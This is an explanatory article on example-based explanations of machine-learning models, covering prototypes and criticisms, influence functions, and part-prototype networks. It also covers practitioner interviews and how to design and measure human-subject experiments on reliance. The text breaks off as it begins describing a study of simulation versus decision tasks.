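# Testing Example-Based Explanations of Machine-Learning Models with Human Subjects

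## What is an example-based explanation?

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model, or the dataset behind it, using selected cases from the data. A person who wants to know why a program marked an email as spam sees other emails instead of a list of weighted words or a set of rules. Part of the appeal comes from psychology. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, cites research on how people use examples in everyday life to understand things and to argue for them.

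Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as the text of an email, to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a learning algorithm sets using training data. For a spam classifier, the training data are past emails, each labelled with its class. For each of these emails, the algorithm computes a loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The algorithm adjusts the parameters until the average loss is low. The classifier can then predict the class of emails that were not in the training data.

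### One email, four explanations

Suppose a spam filter catches a message that says a parcel is stuck at customs and the recipient must pay a small fee through a link. Someone wants to know why the filter caught it.

An explanation can show a few prototypes, which are cases typical of a dataset, class or cluster. For the spam class, these might be a lottery win, an advertisement for pills and a fake warning from a bank. Criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly. They might include a long, courteous letter from a supposed lawyer about an inheritance, or a message with no text and one attachment. The nearest neighbour is the training case most similar to the email being classified, so here it is probably another parcel notice. An influential example is a training case whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the filter's prediction. It might also be about parcels,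 but it could equally be a genuine courier's receipt that somebody mislabelled as spam.

These answers support different conclusions. The prototypes and criticisms describe the spam in the training data, and selecting them doesn't require running the filter. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) therefore lists MMD-critic, the selection method described below, under "before the model".

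Two filters that learned from the same emails would have the same prototypes, even if one filter were excellent and the other useless. Poché and colleagues describe two ways to take the model into account. One is to run the model on the chosen cases and look for errors. The other is to choose the cases in the model's latent space, using the lists of numbers that a network computes internally from each input. *TraNCE* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses MMD-critic to pick training images that represent the concepts a network has learned.

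The usefulness of a nearest neighbour depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure is distance between raw word counts, the neighbour is the email with the most similar wording, regardless of how the filter works. One remedy, which Poché and colleagues trace to Caruana and colleagues, is to measure distance in the network's last hidden layer, just before its decision. Other methods give more weight to the features that matter most to the model. Poché and colleagues find no agreement on which measure is best. Where training data are sparse, even the closest case may be quite different. The model may also put the closest case in the opposite class, which makes it a confusing example to offer in support of a prediction.

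Influence describes how the filter would have differed if it had been trained on a slightly different set of emails. A training email can have a large influence without looking anything like the parcel message.

### How MMD-critic chooses its cases

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argued that prototypes, or typical cases, rarely convey a complex dataset on their own. People over-generalise from them, so they also need to see cases that the prototypes leave out. The paper's method, MMD-critic, picks both kinds of case using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of points are.

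The yardstick needs a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that is large when two cases are similar and close to zero when they are not. For $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a chosen subset $S$ containing $|S|$ of them, the squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

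The first term is the average similarity among all the data, and it is the same for every subset. The second lowers the total when the subset is similar to the data. The third raises the total when the prototypes are similar to each other, as near-duplicates are. A low total means that the subset represents the whole dataset well.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so MMD-critic builds the set greedily. It starts with no cases and repeatedly adds the one that gives the set the lowest squared discrepancy, until it has as many prototypes as the user requested.

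For example, suppose we know only the number of links in each of four spam emails, which is 1, 2, 3 and 12. If the kernel equals 1 for identical emails and halves with each link of difference, the emails with 1 and 2 links have similarity 0.5, those with 1 and 3 have 0.25, and the email with 12 has practically zero similarity to the rest. The first term of the formula is then 6.5/16, or 0.406. If the email with 2 links is the only prototype, its average similarity to the data is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the squared discrepancy is 0.406 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.406. Choosing any other email as the only prototype gives a larger discrepancy.

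| Links in the email | Average similarity to the four emails | Squared MMD as sole prototype | Witness value once "2" is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | (already chosen) |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.91 | +0.25 |

The last column holds the witness function, which MMD-critic uses to find criticisms. At any point $x$ it is the average similarity of $x$ to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

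$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j).$$

A positive value of $f$ marks a region that the prototypes under-represent, and a negative value marks one that they over-represent. MMD-critic uses the absolute value of $f$, which is largest for the email with 12 links (0.25 − 0 = 0.25), so that email becomes the criticism. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes a version that uses the largest signed values instead, which restricts criticisms to cases the prototypes under-represent. When the user wants several criticisms, MMD-critic adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix. This term is higher when the criticisms differ from one another, and without it a cluster of near-identical unusual cases could fill the whole list.

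The toy case also shows a weakness in the method: an email's label depends on how many cases the user requests. If the user requests two prototypes, the greedy search adds the unusual email with 12 links as the second, because the pair 2 and 12 lowers the squared discrepancy to 0.16, compared with 0.22 for 2 and either of its neighbours. If the user also requests one criticism, the method returns one of the ordinary emails with 1 or 3 links, whose witness values have risen to about 0.19. The labels depend on the kernel too. Kim and colleagues left the number of cases and the effect of the kernel to future work, along with kernels that depend on the model under study.

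Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides that share the paper's title, gives conditions under which greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best attainable value of the objective (the first term of the formula minus the squared discrepancy). The conditions require different cases to have very little similarity. With four cases, the similarity between any two can be at most 1/85 of a case's similarity to itself, and with a thousand cases the limit falls to about a billionth. The toy emails are far too similar to meet this limit, and Jitkrittum asks what happens to the condition when the dataset is very large.

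The results are easier to appreciate with photographs. Kim and colleagues, who also ran a small pilot study with people, applied the method to pictures of two dog breeds, measuring similarity with a neural network's numerical description of each picture. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These are features of the collection itself and don't depend on which classifier is later trained on it.

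### Influence on a prediction

Training data attribution is the family of methods that score training cases by their effect on a model's behaviour. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the definition on which most of that work relies. Take a training case $z$ and a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, retrain the model without $z$, and compare the losses:

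$$\tau(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \text{loss on } z_{\text{test}} \text{ after retraining without } z \;-\; \text{loss on } z_{\text{test}} \text{ before}.$$

Suppose the filter's loss on the parcel email is 0.20 and rises to 0.50 after retraining without one courier scam. The influence of that scam is 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30. The filter did worse without it, so it was a helpful training case. If the loss had fallen to 0.05, the influence would have been −0.15 and the case harmful. With the usual logarithmic loss, the rise from 0.20 to 0.50 means that the probability the filter gave the correct label fell from about 82% to about 61%, so even an influence of this size would leave the email in the spam folder.

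Finding the most influential case this way is slow because it takes one retraining for every training case. *Influential Instances*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a model that trains in a day on 1,000 cases. The retrainings would take almost three years unless they ran in parallel.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining by borrowing a technique from robust statistics. Imagine that a training case, instead of disappearing, gets a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss. Calculus gives the direction and speed at which the best parameters move as $\epsilon$ departs from zero. Each case starts with a weight of $1/n$, so deleting it amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and extrapolating that far gives

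$$\tau(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $n$ for the number of training cases, and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss on the training case $z$ would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The other gradient is the same list for the test case, and $\top$ transposes it so that the product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a push on the parameters into a change in their values. A single case can change the parameters a lot in directions where the loss is flat, but only a little where it is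 sharply curved, because a large change there would raise the loss on the other training cases.

With one parameter this is arithmetic. Let there be ten training emails, a gradient of −2 on the parcel email, a gradient of −3 on the courier scam, and a curvature of 2. The estimate is (−2 × −3)/(10 × 2) = +0.30. The gradients have the same sign, so any change to the parameter that helps with one email helps with the other, and losing the scam from the training data hurts the prediction. (Koh and Liang's own influence score is the derivative with respect to added weight, so a helpful case has a negative score. Papers differ on this convention.)

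For a large network, the Hessian is too big to write down, let alone invert. With a million parameters, it would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang therefore estimate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient without forming $H$. They do this once per test case, then combine the result with each training gradient, which takes little computation.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the parameters with the lowest average loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped around them. Koh and Liang checked the estimates against real retraining. For a simple model of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network that did not meet the assumptions, the correlation was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential cases. Poché and colleagues recount that Basu and colleagues later found the estimates fragile in deep networks, and that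 Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates approximate something other than the effect of retraining, which may be just as useful for explanation. If Bae and colleagues are right, the scores remain usable, but for deep networks they can no longer be read as "without this email, the filter would have done that". Nguyen and colleagues also object to the definition itself, because removing one case from the training of a modern network may have no statistically significant effect, which is a reason to study the removal of groups.

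A training example's influence on a prediction can be unrelated to how closely it resembles the input. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, using features from a large image network, and found that some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were of dogs. In a model that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, they found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to classify a test 7 correctly.

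### Networks that classify by comparing parts

The methods described so far select examples after training, or without a model at all. A part-prototype network is an image classifier that compares patches of an image with patches learned from training images, so the examples are part of its computation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first network given this name, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet converts a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. It holds ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length, and measures the distance from every prototype to every cell. Shorter distances give higher similarity scores, and only the best-matching cell counts for each prototype. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, while the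 prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The network multiplies these scores by learned weights, adds them up for each species and converts the totals into probabilities. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so the network can display part of a real photograph beside the part of the new image that matched it.

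### Correct selections that fail to inform

Every method above can calculate correctly and still leave a person with no better understanding of the model, because an example comes without a reason. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may suppose that they are alike because of their colour, while the model responds to their shape. The patches in a part-prototype network can be misread in the same way, since the score of 3.954 is based on distances between lists of numbers and does not identify the feature of the sparrow's head that produced it. A dog that helped a model to recognise a fish is even harder to interpret, because nothing in the picture of the dog shows how it helped.

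A case can also be hard to take in if it is a table row with forty columns rather than a photograph. *Influential Instances* points out that methods which return cases are useful only where there is a good way to represent them. It uses a model that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements as an example. A printed list of the ten most influential penguins is of little use, so the chapter fits a small decision tree to the influence scores. The tree shows that penguins with deep bills mattered most, but this explanation is a rule rather than a set of cases.

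In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed that the most influential training cases are often outliers or mislabelled, because cases with a high loss affect the parameters most, and that the same few cases appear for many predictions. They took a network trained on small photographs of objects and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 entries contained only 4,869 distinct images, and the network gave these images' own labels an average probability of only 0.511. When Barshan and colleagues divided each influence score by a measure of the case's effect on the model as a whole, the lists contained 26,430 distinct images with an average probability of 0.928. The unusual images in the original lists did have the largest estimated effect, and Barshan and colleagues think such lists may suit a developer debugging the model,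 but an end user who asks about one prediction after another would keep seeing the same unusual images.

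## Are the examples meant for repairing a model or for using it?

A developer who builds or repairs a model wants to know what caused an error and how to fix it. An end user, who didn't build the model, wants to know whether to act on its prediction. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly, so anyone testing it with people has to decide first which purpose it is for.

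The errors a developer is trying to fix often come from the data. Labels may be wrong, entries may be missing, or the cases the model is used on may differ from those it was trained on. Debugging is part of the developer's job, so they can spend hours or days on one fault, and they can correct labels, collect more cases and retrain the model. An explanation succeeds if it helps the developer find the cause sooner, and if the retrained model stops making the error without making new ones. It doesn't matter whether the developer likes the explanation or trusts the model more afterwards.

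An end user may have only a few seconds for each case. She can accept the prediction, reject it or ask a colleague, but she can't change the model. For her, an explanation succeeds if she follows more of the model's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones. It can fail through over-reliance, which is following the model when it is wrong, or through under-reliance, which is rejecting the model when it is right. Complementary performance is a higher bar, because it requires the person and the model together to be more accurate than either alone. If a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and the model reads 85, the two together must get at least 86 right. (The next section describes how experiments measure reliance.)

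Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that most explanation methods reveal something about a model without specifying what anyone may change in response. A developer might use the information to alter the training data, while a domain expert might want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model.

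### One wrong label

Suppose the spam filter's training data include a courier's genuine receipt, mislabelled as spam. A genuine delivery notice arrives, and the filter gives it a 40% chance of being legitimate, so the notice goes to the spam folder. Had the filter been trained without the receipt, it would have given the notice a 60% chance. The receipt is a harmful training case, and an attribution method that works correctly will put it near the top of the list.

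A developer who sees the receipt notices the wrong label at once, and from this one example finds a fault that may affect hundreds of messages. She corrects the label, checks the other emails that the same person labelled, retrains the filter, and makes sure that it lets delivery notices through and blocks scams.

The recipient of the notice sees a courier's emailed receipt marked "spam" beside the filter's verdict of "spam". If she takes the label at face value, the receipt seems to support the verdict, and she leaves a genuine notice in the spam folder. Her neighbour receives the customs scam from the previous section, which the filter correctly marks as spam. The mislabelled receipt is again among the most influential examples, this time as a helpful one. He can see that the receipt is genuine, concludes that the filter can't distinguish courier emails from scams, and pays the fee. The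 same receipt has led her to over-rely on the filter and him to under-rely on it, although the influence scores were accurate both times. Many other recipients would have no interest in a stranger's receipt and no way to correct its label.

### Ten interviews in high-risk fields

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners about how they work with models and what they would want from this kind of explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' 2024 paper reports the same interviews, so the two papers are one piece of evidence on this point. The interviews took place between June and September 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers recruited from their own network, looking for people in fields that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as health care and employment.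 Six were developers. The four end users were a doctor, another health worker and two people in human resources who used chatbots.

Three of the end users and one developer had trouble with trust calibration, which means knowing when and how far to trust the system. One chatbot user described wanting to learn about a subject from the chatbot but knowing too little about that subject to judge the answers, a problem that examples would not obviously solve.

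The doctor's main constraint was time. The doctor called curiosity about training data "a luxury" and a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic", and hardly had time to look at an explanation even when the software offered one. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats this as the employer's responsibility, since employers must allow time for explanations if anyone is to consider them. The doctor did say that cases similar to the current one would be of interest for calibrating trust. These would be nearest neighbours, which need not be the cases that most influenced the prediction. The chatbot users wanted examples that would help them ask better questions.

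The developers worked mainly on data. Several used standard model designs and spent most of their effort on curating the training set, and two of them checked the quality of the data before they looked at the model at all. They named many kinds of fault:

- Five of the six mentioned missing entries or missing labels.
- Two mentioned wrong labels, and two mentioned shifts between training and use.
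- Others described measurements in the wrong unit, dates that the software read as whole numbers, and outdated records that nobody had removed.

Researchers commonly evaluate attribution methods by how well they find mislabelled cases. For these developers, that test would cover only one of several faults, and not the most common one.

None of the ten participants had heard of training data attribution before the interviewer described it to them, but they were generally positive about the idea. One developer doubted that a single training case could be informative in a large dataset and thought groups of cases would be more interesting. Because of the interviews, Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on developers from then on. That was a reasonable choice for a follow-up study, but interviews with four end users from the researchers' own network are not enough to show that end users have little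 use for training examples.

### A mock debugging tool

Nguyen and colleagues ran the follow-up from June to August 2024, recruiting people who had experience developing models. They received 34 responses and discarded three poor ones. Of the remaining 31 participants, 18 worked in industry and 14 in academia (the categories overlapped). Each received €25.

Participants imagined working for a company that makes an app for identifying birds and for one that makes an app for scoring credit applications, in either order. In each scenario, a mock debugging tool showed them one error by the model and training cases relevant to it. The researchers had generated the tool's contents with real models and public datasets. Participants could change three settings and then submit the combination they found most useful for understanding the error.

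One setting defined a training case's relevance as the effect of either removing it, changing its label to the next most likely class, or giving it ten times its normal weight. The extra weight stood in for collecting more data of the same kind. Another setting was the measure of that effect, which could be the change in the loss, in the probability of the true class, or in the probability of the class the model had predicted. The last setting was the number of training cases shown, from one to ten. The standard definition of attribution corresponds to removal, loss and a single case.

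| Choice | Birds | Credit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 33% | 42% | 38% |
| Changed label | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Extra weight | 37% | 42% | 39% |
| Loss | 60% | 35% | 48% |
| Probability of the true class | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| One or two cases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three to nine cases | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| Ten cases | 67% | 61% | 64% |

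Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the choices differed from an even split and corrected for the number of tests. They found no significant preference for removal or for loss. The preference for ten cases was significant in both scenarios (p < 0.001 for birds and p = 0.002 for credit).

The result for removal is easy to believe because the choices were spread almost evenly. The result for loss is less certain. In the bird scenario, the percentages correspond to 18 choices of loss, 9 of the true class and 3 of the predicted class. A chi-squared test of those counts against an even split gives p ≈ 0.003 before correction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's corrected value of 1. A preference for loss in the bird scenario would also make sense. Some participants explained that loss accounts for all the classes, which is useful with many kinds of bird, while a probability is easier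 to understand with only two possible outcomes. The same test gives p ≈ 0.06 when both scenarios are pooled.

Ten was the most cases the tool offered, so the preference for ten shows only that participants wanted more than one or two. Most of them might have taken twenty. In their written answers, they said that a group of cases gives a better overview of an error and lets them check a suspicion about its cause. They also wanted the group to be varied but small enough to keep the analysis manageable.

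The written answers also help explain why participants didn't favor any single action. They first guessed what had gone wrong, then chose an action based on that guess. Those who suspected that the training images were too uniform, for instance, proposed collecting new images or generating variations of the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues counted 26 responses that called for attribution by adding data, which would reveal what the training set lacked, and 11 that fitted attribution by removing a group of cases, with the effect measured by loss. The interest in adding data is a problem for example-based explanations, which can only show cases that somebody has already collected. Some participants also wanted to group the model's errors, because a single mistake may be one instance of a wider problem.

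These results don't show whether the examples would have helped anyone repair a model. Participants did not retrain a model, and the study did not score their diagnoses against a known fault. Looking at ten cases took little effort in a mock tool, but in real work each extra case takes time to inspect. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest improvement in performance, so their choices may reflect the numbers on the screen rather than the usefulness of the examples. Others found the interface unfamiliar. The study also had no control condition with the same number of randomly picked cases, so a developer who liked ten influential cases might have liked ten random ones just as much. To settle these points, researchers have to plant faults in a dataset and count how many people find and fix them. A later section covers experiments of that kind.

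### Who uses explanations inside organisations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and many of them hoped explanations would help with debugging. The other thirty or so described the explanation tools their organisations had tried or put into use. Engineers were the most common audience for explanations, which they used mainly to check a model before its release.

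Bhatt and colleagues concluded that most deployments did not serve end users, but they sometimes use that term for the people whom a decision affects, such as loan applicants. Of the eight deployments in their summary table, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, some of whom act on a model's output. Six used feature importance, which scores the parts of the input (such as income or age) by their contribution to the prediction, and none of the eight showed training cases.

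More than half of the organisations favoured Koh and Liang's influence functions for finding influential training cases, but only one, an insurance business, had deployed them. It wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most affected their premiums. The computation was too slow. When the business did run it, many of the influential cases were outliers that mattered for every driver, like those in the photograph lists of Barshan and colleagues, so they could not explain why one driver's premium differed from another's.

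Later findings are less clear, partly because each study counts something different. In the 42 interviews for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one practitioner reported using explanation techniques in production to increase trustworthiness. Others said people without technical knowledge found the tools' output hard to interpret.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who apply explanations to language models, ten of them in industry. Their motive was more often to justify a model's output than to debug it, usually to win clients' trust or comply with regulations. All 15 used methods that score the words in the input, and 11 said their methods did not meet their needs. One interviewee said a useful explanation would point out the training cases behind wrong decisions, but none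 reported using a method that does so.

Justifying a model has a different success criterion from helping end users, although the two can look alike. A client who trusts a model may follow its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. If a company judges its explanations by whether clients accept the product, it could count an increase in over-reliance as a success.

The most recent survey is by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a project in which they had used explanations. About 62% had intended the explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields and 29% for non-experts, with some respondents naming more than one audience. Only three of the 34 had used training data attribution, while 71% had used feature attribution, another name for feature importance. The intended audience seems wider than the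 one Bhatt and colleagues described, but the survey can't establish a trend. About 71% of the respondents were academics, and they reported whom they had in mind, not who read the explanations. 44% said they had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. They found that before 2022, teams mostly improvised their work on explanations. Studies since 2023 describe more formal requirements, and in health care and finance, companies now more often assign practitioners to design explanations with domain experts. This suggests that more effort is going into serving end users, but it doesn't show whether that effort affects their decisions. Of the studies reviewed, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

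## How is a study with human subjects built, and what can it show?

In a controlled experiment, researchers give comparable groups the same task, change one thing (such as whether people see examples) and compare the results. They first have to decide what the examples are supposed to achieve. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, give recommendations based on their own experiments with advice about insulin doses, and they begin with this decision. They separated three effects that are easy to lump together as "trust":

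- Understanding is knowing how the system will behave in a new situation, and why.
- Persuasive power is an explanation's capacity to make people follow advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.
- Task performance is the accuracy of the decisions people make with the system's help.

They also recommend drawing a diagram of how these effects should influence one another. In their own diagram, understanding improved performance, while persuasive power reduced it because some of the advice was wrong. If the results contradict the diagram, researchers know which assumption to give up.

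### Six tasks, from ratings to repairs

The easiest task is to ask people to rate an explanation. The recipient of the parcel email might score the examples from 1 to 5 for clarity, or say how much she trusts the filter. Ratings are useful because people may not use a tool they dislike, but ratings are poor evidence of understanding. In one of van der Waa and colleagues' experiments, participants' ratings of their own understanding were practically uncorrelated with how well they predicted the system's advice (r = −0.007).

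In a sorting task, participants use the examples to put new cases into groups. They might see three prototypes each of parcel scams, lottery scams and fake bank warnings, then sort twenty new emails. Kim and colleagues used such a task in their pilot study of MMD-critic. Good scores show that the examples convey what distinguishes the groups, but not that participants understand the model, because they can do the whole task without one.

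A simulation task asks participants to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. This tests knowledge of the model, but the scores are easy to misread. If a spam filter is right about 80% of emails, someone who knows spam well can ignore the examples, label every email correctly and still score 80%. Researchers can separate knowledge of the filter from knowledge of spam only on the emails the filter gets wrong. The task also makes people study the explanation, which they might not do otherwise.

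Researchers can instead show participants the output and ask whether it is right. This tests whether examples help people detect errors, provided that the researchers count false alarms as well as detected errors. Otherwise, a participant who answers "wrong" every time would get a perfect score despite rejecting every correct output. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since if 80% of the outputs are right, a participant can score 80% by always answering "right" and detecting no errors. Even a good result may not carry over to daily use, because being asked whether an output is right prompts people to look for errors.

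For an end user, the most realistic task is to make a decision with the model's advice. Participants see the filter's verdict, decide whether the email is spam, and may ignore the filter and its examples. If the researchers know the correct answers, they can tell whether the examples improved decisions. They can't tell from the decisions alone why a participant agreed with the filter, because she may have learned something from the example or already thought the same. A volunteer with no money at risk may also check an email less carefully than someone who could lose some.

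The realistic task for a developer is to find a planted fault. Researchers might label every courier receipt in the training data as spam, train the filter, and show its influential examples to only half of the developers. Because the researchers know the fault, they can score and time each diagnosis. Ideally the developers also repair the fault, and the researchers test the retrained filter on new emails. But planted faults may be tidier than natural ones, and participants know there is something to find.

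### Reliance as a proportion

Over-reliance and under-reliance have different denominators:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs followed}}{\text{wrong outputs shown}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{right outputs shown}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer.

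| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| Over-reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 10/80 = 12.5% |

The examples made people more sceptical of the model's answers, whether right or wrong, so they caught six more errors but also rejected six more correct answers. A researcher who measures only accuracy will therefore conclude that the examples did nothing, while one who measures only over-reliance will report a large success. People's 82% accuracy with the model beats the model's own 80%, but it counts as complementary performance only if people alone also score below 82%. If they score 85% alone, they would do better without the model.

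*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Sixteen reported decision accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance in this form. Without a measure of under-reliance, researchers can overlook cases where people become more sceptical and reject correct advice.

The two rates also determine how accuracy depends on the share of errors that participants see. For yes-or-no questions, if the model's accuracy is $a$, over-reliance is $O$ and under-reliance is $U$, then

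$$\text{accuracy of decisions} = a(1-U) + (1-a)(1-O).$$

If the reliance rates in the table stay the same and only the model changes, the examples raise participants' accuracy from 62.5% to about 74% with a model that is right half the time, but lower it from about 92% to 86% with one that is right 95% of the time. Experimenters have a reason to show many errors, because otherwise each participant would see too few to measure over-reliance. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment on following advice, a third of the advice was wrong. An average from such an experiment can make a warning look more useful than it would be with a model that rarely fails. Recalculating the average for a better model corrects this only roughly, since people may rely on a model more as they see it make fewer mistakes.

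Two outcomes with the same accuracy can also do very different amounts of harm. Paying a scammer is worse than finding a delivery notice in the spam folder, so the people who receive the filter's verdicts might prefer the right-hand column of the table.

A participant's answer can also match the model's advice without being influenced by it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. This allows two more measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the model's right answer, of the cases where her first answer was wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her right first answer, of the cases where she was right and the model was wrong. But answering first makes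 people think about the case before they see the advice, and earlier research found that this can improve their final decisions. If real users will see the filter's verdict immediately, a two-step experiment may make them look more careful than they are.

### What to compare the examples with

In the no-model condition, participants work alone, which gives the baseline for complementary performance. In the prediction-only condition, they see the model's output without an explanation. Researchers need this condition to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the prediction. If people classify 60% of emails correctly alone and 80% with the filter's prediction and some examples, the prediction may account for the whole gain.

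In a random-example control, people see the same number of cases, picked at random. Suppose people reach 72% accuracy with the verdict alone, 79% with the verdict and three random emails, and 80% with the verdict and three nearest neighbours. Seeing some emails helped, perhaps because it reminded people what spam looks like or slowed them down, but the method that selected the neighbours added only one point. Without this control, the whole eight-point gain would seem to come from the method.

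Comparing examples with another type of explanation, such as a list of suspicious words, helps someone choose between the two, but it can't show that either is better than no explanation. The comparison is also unfair if one display is neater than the other, so van der Waa and colleagues recommend pilot-testing the displays and measuring their usability separately.

### Participants, sample size and analysis plans

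In a within-subjects design, every participant sees every condition. Comparing each person with herself removes differences in ability, such as skill at recognising spam. But she keeps what she learned from the examples after they are removed. Researchers can vary the order of the conditions, which spreads this carry-over evenly but doesn't eliminate it. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition. Nothing carries over, but researchers need more people because differences in ability add noise. Van der Waa and colleagues chose this design and ran separate experiments on understanding and on reliance, so that learning in one part would not affect another.

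A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between people and $\delta$ is the true difference that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level. If over-reliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 100 people per group. Van der Waa and colleagues had 45 participants in each experiment, divided among three conditions. With 15 people per group and the same spread, the smallest difference that researchers could expect to detect is about 26 points. A non-significant result from groups of that size leaves a lot of room for a real effect.

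Sample sizes are often larger now. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 used lay people and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis doubt that such results carry over to people who do the task for a living. Van der Waa and colleagues defend testing healthy adults instead of diabetes patients, whose knowledge and misconceptions about the disease vary widely. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Studies of lay people can show whether a style of explanation tends to persuade, but not whether it would help a doctor, who may notice that a supposedly similar patient differs in some important way.

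Van der Waa and colleagues also recommend using a controlled setting where possible, measuring behaviour as well as collecting ratings, and not telling participants that the explanations are being tested. A participant who knows this may study the examples more closely than she would at work.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analyses before collecting data. It matters because an experiment on explanations can easily measure trust, preference, effort, speed and several kinds of accuracy, and each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Excluding participants can also change a result. In one of van der Waa and colleagues' analyses, leaving out a single participant who had rarely followed the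 advice changed the outcome. Such an exclusion may be justified, but readers can judge it more easily if the researchers set the rule before collecting data.

### When a simulation task and a decision task disagree

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments in which participants saw the same 24 photographs of meals. For each one, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the meal's nutrients. A simulated AI answered with 75% accuracy, and its six errors came at fixed points in the sequence.

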